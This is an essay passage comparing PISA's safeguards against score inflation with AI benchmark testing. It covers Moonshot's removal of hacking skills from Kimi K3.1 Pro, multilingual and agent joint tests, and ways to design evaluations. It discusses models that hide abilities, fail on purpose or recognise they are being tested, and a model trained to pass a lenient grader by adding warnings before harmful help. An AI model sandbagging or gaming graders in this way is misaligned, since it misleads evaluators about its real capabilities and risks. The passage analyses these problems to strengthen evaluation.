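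PISA matters so little to pupils that offering some American pupils money made them try harder. AI companies have more at stake, because they compete for customers and investors, and in South Korea benchmark scores helped decide which of them received public support. The buyers Hardy and colleagues interviewed rarely trusted a score enough to base a big decision on it, so companies may overestimate what a high score is worth. But the benefits they expect are enough to create pressure to score well.

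Few companies compete seriously in AI, so each can watch all the others closely. They can also lower their standards together, as four leading developers did when they weakened their pledges to pause, and then none of them stands out. Nine companies are also too few for researchers to separate the effect of a grade from that of a lawsuit or a new law.

PISA's scale has lasted long enough for K-12 Dive to report that American mathematics scores were 18 points lower in 2022 than in 2003. AI tests can be too hard one year and too easy soon afterwards. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on its CyScenarioBench hacking test at the end of 2025, and that leading closed models have since scored above zero. A test can't rank models when they all fail or all pass. Tests that are useful only briefly have less influence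 on companies, because a company with a bad result can wait for the next test, but their questions also have less time to leak.

Unlike a poor PISA result, an AI model's hacking results might help criminals by showing them which model to download. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing in any of 41 tasks involving V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average, according to TechInformed. Totals like these help defenders judge the danger and give attackers little more than a hint. Working attacks would be much more useful to criminals, so evaluators have good reason to keep them private, but outsiders then have to take more of the result on trust.

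### When a low score is the goal

Schools have no real counterpart to a test of dangerous ability. Campbell heard of remedial programmes that wanted low scores, but only on the first test. An AI company may want its model to stay bad at hacking, or at least to look bad at it, because a low score can spare the company extra safeguards or a delayed release. The company can get a low score by removing the ability or by hiding it.

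Moonshot tried removing security-related training from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to exploit software flaws grew steadily during this extra training. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

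Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The share of tasks that the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the removal prevented about a sixth of the improvement. It might also do little to stop an attacker who keeps trying. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the versions before and after the removal would succeed on about 54% and 43% of single attempts, and both would solve over 99% of tasks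 within ten attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some of the gap would probably remain.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That standard depends on what other models can do, so it loosens whenever a rival's model gets better at hacking. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, and removing hacking ability took Kimi from above that score to below it. Moonshot may also have had legal reasons. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. The training almost certainly began before then, but Moonshot may have expected such rules.

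A single score can't show whether a company has removed an ability or hidden it, because the score depends on two things:

score = share of tasks the model can solve × share of those it solves when tested

A score of 81% could come from a model that can solve 81% of the tasks and solves every task it can, or from one that can solve 90.5% but fails or refuses about one in ten of those (0.905 × 0.895 ≈ 0.81). The second model's safeguards might make it refuse, its maker might have trained it to fail, or it might fail because it recognised the test.

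The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can try to train away its refusals. A user could also teach a model an ability it lacks, but that takes more work than uncovering a hidden one. The British and American testers assessed ability and restraint separately. TechInformed reports that they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, and also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

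In Moonshot's case, removal is the more believable explanation. The company changed the training data and published a comparison of results with and without the change, which few developers do. A company that wanted to fake harmlessness is also unlikely to have settled for 81%.

### When a model takes a pupil's test

PISA's designers wrote its questions for 15-year-olds, and they may not measure the same skill in a model. The OECD gave PISA tasks to two early versions of GPT, and both beat the average student in reading. In October 2025, *PISA-BENCH* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) presented a harder test, made up of 122 public questions with pictures from 2012 and earlier, in English and translated into five other languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o, already an old model by then, did best, with 71% right in English and 67.8% on average across the six languages.

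The models did worst on questions about space and shape, such as counting dice as seen from above, with error rates ranging from 50% to 79%. These results come from an earlier generation of AI, but misread pictures still caused most of the mistakes that leading models made on Humanity's First Exam a year later.

Haller and colleagues also estimated the models' PISA scores from the few questions with published difficulty figures. GPT-4o answered every available reading question correctly. PISA's formula gives no finite score for a perfect result, so the researchers capped it at 800. They write that the models did worse than people in mathematics, yet their table lists a mathematics score of 576 for GPT-4o when tested in English, and 481 for American pupils in 2012. They rightly warn against treating such figures as proof that models match or exceed pupils on the full test.

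Haller and colleagues tested for contamination by removing the pictures from the questions. One small model's accuracy fell from 60% to 35%, which they took as evidence that the models had not memorised the questions. The fall shows that the model relied on the pictures. But the researchers had checked that each question needed its picture, so a model that still gets 35% right without them has either guessed well or remembered some of the answers.

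More questions wouldn't solve the deeper problem, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain with a concept called measurement invariance. If X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability and g for the group a test-taker belongs to, a fair comparison between groups requires

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

In words, once someone knows a test-taker's ability, learning whether it is a pupil or a model should not change which answers they expect.

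Suppose a test has two questions, a dice-counting task with a difficulty of −1 for pupils and a long word problem with a difficulty of 1. A model solves the word problem but miscounts the dice. Because it got one of the two answers right, PISA's formula (with a = 1) puts its proficiency at 0. A pupil at that level has a 73% chance of counting the dice correctly and a 27% chance of solving the word problem. If the model always solves the word problem and miscounts the dice, its score is a poor guide to what it will get right next time.

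Real models and students find different things hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to judge the difficulty of exam questions that real students had tried. The correlation between the models' difficulty rankings and the students' averaged only 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order. The match was even worse when Li and colleagues measured difficulty by which questions the models got wrong. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that the newer GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate how hard questions were. Test-makers who use a model to write questions should therefore still try them out on pupils.

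None of this matters much when people care about the task itself. An attack that gives a model control of a computer works whether or not the model has anything like a human hacker's skill. It becomes a problem when someone uses a score to predict performance on other tasks, as employers do with exam results.

### Is the analogy misleading?

The best argument against the analogy is that the main tool of school research, checking one test against another, assumes a human mind. A child whose reading has truly improved should do better on any sensible reading test, but a model can be excellent at one task and very poor at another that looks almost the same to a person. A gap between two AI tests may therefore reflect an odd pattern of abilities rather than inflated scores. On tests of dangerous ability, the good result may also be a low score instead of a high one.

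The best argument for applying the evidence from schools to AI is that people cause the distortions, and the people in both settings are much alike. Campbell's law requires a number that captures only part of a goal, someone who gains from that number, and an easier way to raise it than doing the work. It doesn't depend on how children learn. AI companies meet all three conditions, and the same behaviour has already appeared in them.

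The second argument is stronger where it concerns the behaviour of companies, and the first where it concerns the meaning of a model's score. Researchers can also answer part of the first by matching questions closely, as Zhang and colleagues did with school arithmetic. So the direction of the school findings is a better guide than their size, and high-stakes state tests are a better guide than PISA. From the safest to the least safe, the main findings rank roughly as follows:

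1. Ranks exaggerate small differences. This is simple arithmetic, and it applies to models as much as to countries.
2. A rising score needs checking on questions that nobody could prepare for. Researchers have found inflated scores in both fields, though Kentucky's figures can't predict how large the inflation will be in AI.
3. Whoever chooses what takes the test can change the result. Sweden left out some of its pupils, and Meta entered a special version of Llama 4.
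4. Effort moves towards whatever the test covers. The theory fits AI companies well, but there is little direct evidence of how much safety work they have given up for higher scores.
5. Bad publicity changes policy. Companies did disclose more after the transparency index, but poor safety grades did not stop them from weakening costly promises.
6. Preparing for an outside test improves the organisation that takes it. AI companies probably have less to learn from outside testers than education ministries did.
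7. Comparison improves the thing it measures. The gains that Bergbauer and colleagues found depended on how schools used tests to teach children, and nothing similar links a leaderboard to safer AI.

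## Can test design prevent the distortion?

PISA scores have not risen the way scores on the state tests in Texas and Kentucky did, partly because pupils and teachers gain nothing from a good result and partly because the OECD has strict rules about how countries run the test. AI evaluators can't make companies care less about their scores, but they can copy some of the OECD's rules.

### Secret questions on a steady scale

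The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) allow only approved staff, and pupils during the test, to see the questions. Schools may tell pupils how long the test is and show them questions the OECD has released, but they may not run drills or practice tests meant to raise scores. National organisers may not reward pupils, teachers or schools for a good result. Teachers may not supervise pupils they teach in a tested subject, and supervisors must read their instructions from a script.

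The OECD's contractors choose ten test sessions in each country for independent monitors to visit. This is a light check. If one of 150 tested schools broke the rules, the monitors would have a 7% chance of visiting it. If a tenth of the schools did, they would have about a two in three chance of visiting at least one.

The OECD ties each round to earlier ones by repeating old questions, mostly unchanged. Suppose that pupils got 60% of these repeated questions right in 2022 and 57% in 2025, but only 50% of the new questions. The three-point drop on the repeated questions suggests that pupils did worse. The seven-point gap between the repeated and new questions in 2025 suggests that the new ones are harder. If a repeated question leaked, higher scores on it would look like progress, so the OECD has to keep these questions secret for years.

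No pupil who takes PISA sees the whole test. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), the designers sort questions into clusters and spread the clusters evenly across many versions of the test. They also vary the order, since pupils do worse when they are tired. With four clusters, they could make six booklets: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. If 6,000 pupils shared these booklets equally, 3,000 would answer each cluster, but nobody would answer more than half of the questions. A teacher who got hold of one booklet would know only part of the test.

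Most countries now use a computer version that also adapts. It chooses a pupil's later questions based on how they did on earlier ones, as the UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England* explains. An ordinary school exam could not easily work like this, because pupils would complain that their neighbours had easier questions. PISA can do this because international tests report results only for groups, which *Large-Scale Assessments in International Contexts* (2026) describes as important to their design.

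### Who is missing, and what changes in translation

A country may leave out no more than 5% of its eligible pupils. Whole schools, such as very remote ones, can make up to half of that, and individual pupils the rest. A pupil who struggles with the language of the test can be exempted only if they have had less than a year of lessons in it. At least 85% of the chosen schools and 80% of the chosen pupils must take part, though replacement schools can make up some of a shortfall in schools.

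These limits cap what a country can gain from a convenient sample, but only if someone enforces them. A panel of experts reviews each country's data and advises the OECD on what to do, according to the OECD's *Reader's Guide*. In 2025 the OECD put a warning beside six countries, including Canada and the United States (OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025*). It did not put one beside the United Kingdom, whose exclusions outside Scotland had reached 7.6%.

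Translation can distort a comparison even when the sample is perfect. The OECD supplies questions in English and French, two translators work separately, and the country combines their versions. Outside checkers review the result, and a trial the year before the main test shows whether a question produces unusual results in one language. England's report still warns that some questions may be harder in some languages than in others, and cites research from 2014 and 2016 that found such problems.

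### When a gap between two scores is real

Suppose that two countries are 4 points apart and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5

The 95% range for the true gap is 4 ± 1.96 × 3.5, or roughly −3 to 11 points. The country with the higher score is still more likely to be ahead, but the gap would have to be about 7 points to establish the order.

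The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* lists the countries with which each participant is statistically tied. The United States came 13th in science with 502 points and tied with 13 others, from the United Kingdom in eighth place to Belgium in 21st. Finland scored two points more but tied with only five countries, and it was significantly below the United Kingdom while the United States was not, because the American score is less precise. A long list of ties can therefore reflect imprecise data as well as closely grouped scores.

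Some governments publish a range of ranks. The Northern Voices reports that Lithuania's agency gave the country's position as 20th to 29th out of 91. A range can still overstate a country's position. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Summary of Estonia's PISA 2025 results* (2026) places Estonia first to third among OECD countries in science, but the OECD's comparison shows Japan significantly ahead, so second to third would have been fairer.

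Careful statistics haven't stopped people from using ranks. England's report says the rankings would probably change if pupils took the test again. Yet Cormann's foreword to the OECD's international results praises systems for "ranking within the top ten" in all three subjects.

### Which of these safeguards AI tests have

| PISA's safeguard | AI counterpart | In use? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
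| Secret questions | Private test sets | Yes, at CAISI for example | Outsiders can't inspect the questions |
| Link questions | Old models retested on new questions | Sometimes | Old models must stay available |
| Rotated booklets on one scale | Item response models that combine several benchmarks | Yes, at CAISI and Epoch AI | They assume that much the same questions are hard for every model |
| Outside supervisors | Tests by institutes and independent evaluators | Yes, alongside companies' own tests | Companies control access to closed models |
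| Limits on exclusions | Rules against reporting only the best version | Rarely | Companies must disclose failed attempts |
| Minimum response rates | A minimum share of companies tested | No | An incomplete table would go unpublished |
| Translation checks | Native speakers who adapt and check the questions | In the Network's joint tests | Slow, skilled work |
| Error margins | Repeated runs and confidence intervals | Unevenly | More computing |
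| Ranges of rank | Grades or tiers | Yes, in the AI Safety Index for example | Tiny differences matter at the boundaries |

The rule against reporting only the best version is the weakest of these. LMArena's "provisional" label covers only versions tested on LMArena's site, and outsiders cannot count those a company tries in private. Evaluators could ask companies to register their versions in advance, but retesting the winner on new questions would be simpler, and it works even if the company never discloses how many others it tried.

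### The Network's guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026, is meant for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers automatically. It mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out how to build new tests and how to interpret results, and it also excludes:

- tests of AI agents
- attempts to break through a model's safeguards
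- measures of how a model tends to behave
- assessments that need an expert's judgement
- studies of how much AI helps people compared with, say, an internet search

These exclusions cover many of the evaluations that matter most for safety, including the British test of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gray Swan's measurements of cheating. The Network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them, and it directs readers to other guidance on agents. According to UK AISI, the Network's members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next round of work.

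The guidance recommends that evaluators always mark answers in the same way, but choose their instructions according to what they want to measure. If they want to know how well one set of instructions works, they should give it to every model. If they want to know the most each model can do, they should adapt the instructions to each one, which is part of elicitation.

The choice between standard and tailored instructions can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 60 with standard instructions and 75 with instructions written for it, while model B scores 65 and 70. B is better for a customer who will use the standard instructions, but A is more capable, so a safety evaluator should worry about A. A leaderboard with one score per model can show only one of these rankings.

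Elicitation also creates a new way to inflate scores. An evaluator who tries fifty sets of instructions and reports the best result on the same questions has partly selected for luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups:

1. a few questions, perhaps two to five, for getting to know how the model behaves
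2. 70–80% of the questions for adjusting the instructions and settings
3. 20–30% of the questions for the final score, which evaluators should not look at until they have finished adjusting

This protection makes scores less precise. If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. If the evaluator reserves only 100 of those questions for the final score, the standard error rises to 4 points. Two models would then have to score about 11 points apart before the evaluator could be confident which was better, assuming their errors were independent. According to the guidance, a large test needs a smaller share of questions for adjustment, so the loss of precision mainly affects short tests.

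The decision to automate grading can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", so evaluators may end up measuring something other than what they care about. Testers then face the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. An institute that can mark 10,000 multiple-choice answers overnight has a reason to neglect questions that take an expert an afternoon to mark. The Network advises evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate, and to compare the machine's marks with human ones on a representative sample.

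Under the guidance, evaluators should also report error margins, keep records of the settings they tried and rejected, and check what the model did during the test for cheating and signs that it knew it was being tested. A model that never mentions the test may still have recognised it, and the guidance offers no reliable way to find out. PISA's designers did not face this problem, because pupils are supposed to know they are taking a test.

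### A joint test in ten languages

The Network's members have also practised testing together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise from early 2025 that tested whether the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were as safe in other languages as in English. Singapore's institute led the work and ran the tests in all ten languages, including French and Telugu. The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to trick the models. Another model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades.

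On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against prompts meant to trick the models. On those prompts, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages. Most results came from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

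The grading model's verdicts differed from human ones most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15%). The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. The model's most common mistake was to approve answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model approved the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the human checker thought it encouraged the idea.

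A company could easily exploit that mistake by training its model to score well with such a grader. The model could then raise its safety score by adding warnings, without withholding any dangerous information. The remedy is the human check, but it requires skilled speakers of every language, and the exercise had only a few for most languages.

Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, objected to part of the design. It had translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there. PISA's translators check that a question means the same thing everywhere, but evaluators of AI safety must also check whether the right answer is the same.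 Canada urged the Network to consider regional differences when choosing questions for later exercises.

### A joint test of agents

The next exercise, from July 2025, covered AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the main aim was improving methods, "not ranking models". UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity.

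In the first part, two unnamed models worked as agents in nine languages. They behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. One model's best result in any language was about 57%, and the other's was about 35%. These rates were far below those in the earlier conversation test, but the models and tasks differed, so the figures are only weak evidence that agents are less safe than chatbots.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the organisers used two grading models this time, one of the lessons they took from the language test. The graders disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. If people passed 40% of an agent's attempts and a grader wrongly passed another 23%, the published figure would be 63%, but it would still be 40% if the same number of errors were split evenly between wrong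 passes and wrong fails. Evaluators therefore need to report which way a grader errs as well as how often.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two more unnamed models on the same public tests and varied the settings. One model did worse when the testers made its output more random, while the other's results hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the models could use produced almost no extra successes. A setting that is fair to one model may therefore handicap another, so it makes sense to try several settings on a few tasks first.

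The testers also found faults in the simulated computers in 13–40% of the tasks the models failed. Suppose a model fails 50 of 100 tasks, and 20 of those failures involved such faults. Its score is 50% if the testers keep every task, but 62.5% if they drop the faulty ones. UK AISI suggests that evaluators consider leaving out tasks that repeatedly fail because of these faults. That is sensible, but AI testing has no equivalent of PISA's 5% limit, so an evaluator has a lot of freedom to choose the more convenient score.

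Both exercises used models that are now old. Their value is in the mistakes they uncovered while little depended on the results.

### What the safeguards cost

Keeping test questions secret makes them less likely to leak, but also harder to check. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but had not settled how much to share. Canada's institute has since argued for openness about methods and "selective disclosure" of anything that could help an attacker or leak into training data. Outsiders would still find it hard to spot faulty questions under this approach. OpenAI found serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified only because its engineers could read the tasks.

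PISA partly addresses this problem by having experts from many countries review its questions before the test. AI institutes could likewise show private questions to a second evaluator with no stake in the result. Secrecy is also harder to maintain in AI, because an evaluator testing a closed model usually sends the questions to the developer's computers. A contract can forbid the company to keep them, but the evaluator has little way of checking. It is therefore safest for the evaluator not to reuse those questions.

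Fresh questions make trends harder to follow, which is why the OECD reuses old ones. AI evaluators can give last year's model this year's questions, whereas the OECD cannot give its latest test to the 15-year-olds of 2015 as they were then. The old and new models take the same test, and the questions are new to both. This lets evaluators retire questions quickly without losing the trend. It works best for models that anyone can download, because companies eventually withdraw their closed ones.

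When a test is designed to prevent distortion, its influence is the hardest thing to keep. The results of the Network's joint tests carried no names, so companies had almost no reason to cheat, but they also didn't have to explain poor results to their customers. Grades are a compromise between anonymity and a league table, but they concentrate the pressure near the grade boundaries. If a pass requires 70 points, a company with 69 has a strong reason to find one more, while a company with 50 may not bother.

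### Can better design defeat the incentive?

Sceptics reply that ministers will still want better ranks and companies better scores, so if designers block one shortcut, someone will look for another. Kentucky's experience supports them. Its state test relied heavily on written answers and collections of pupils' work, partly so that teachers would prepare pupils for it by teaching well, but its scores were still badly inflated.

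Test design can make a difference. Companies can't memorise questions that haven't been written yet, and PISA's ban on rewards targets the incentive itself. But the OECD can enforce its rules by withholding a country's results or marking them with a warning, whereas the Network's guidance is voluntary and addressed to evaluators, so it cannot stop a company from advertising its own score.

An experiment could show who is right. An independent body would write a large bank of questions and divide it at random into an announced test and a hidden one. Over the following year it would measure

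inflation = gain on the announced test − gain on the hidden test

An experiment could compare score gains in public and secret testing, using the new safeguards on some tests but not others and giving all of them the same publicity. Suppose scores on the unprotected tests rose by 20 points in public and 12 in secret, an inflation of 8 points, while inflation on the protected tests was only 3 points. The safeguards would have worked for that year. Sceptics expect companies to find ways round them, so the experiment would have to continue for several rounds, with new hidden questions each time. The sceptics would be right if inflation on the protected tests climbed back towards 8 points, and wrong if it stayed near 3 while the scores still mattered to customers.

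The hidden test would not detect whether the company had neglected other work, because it covers the same subjects as the announced test. The researchers would therefore also need to track something that neither test rewards, such as how quickly the company fixes safety problems that outsiders report.
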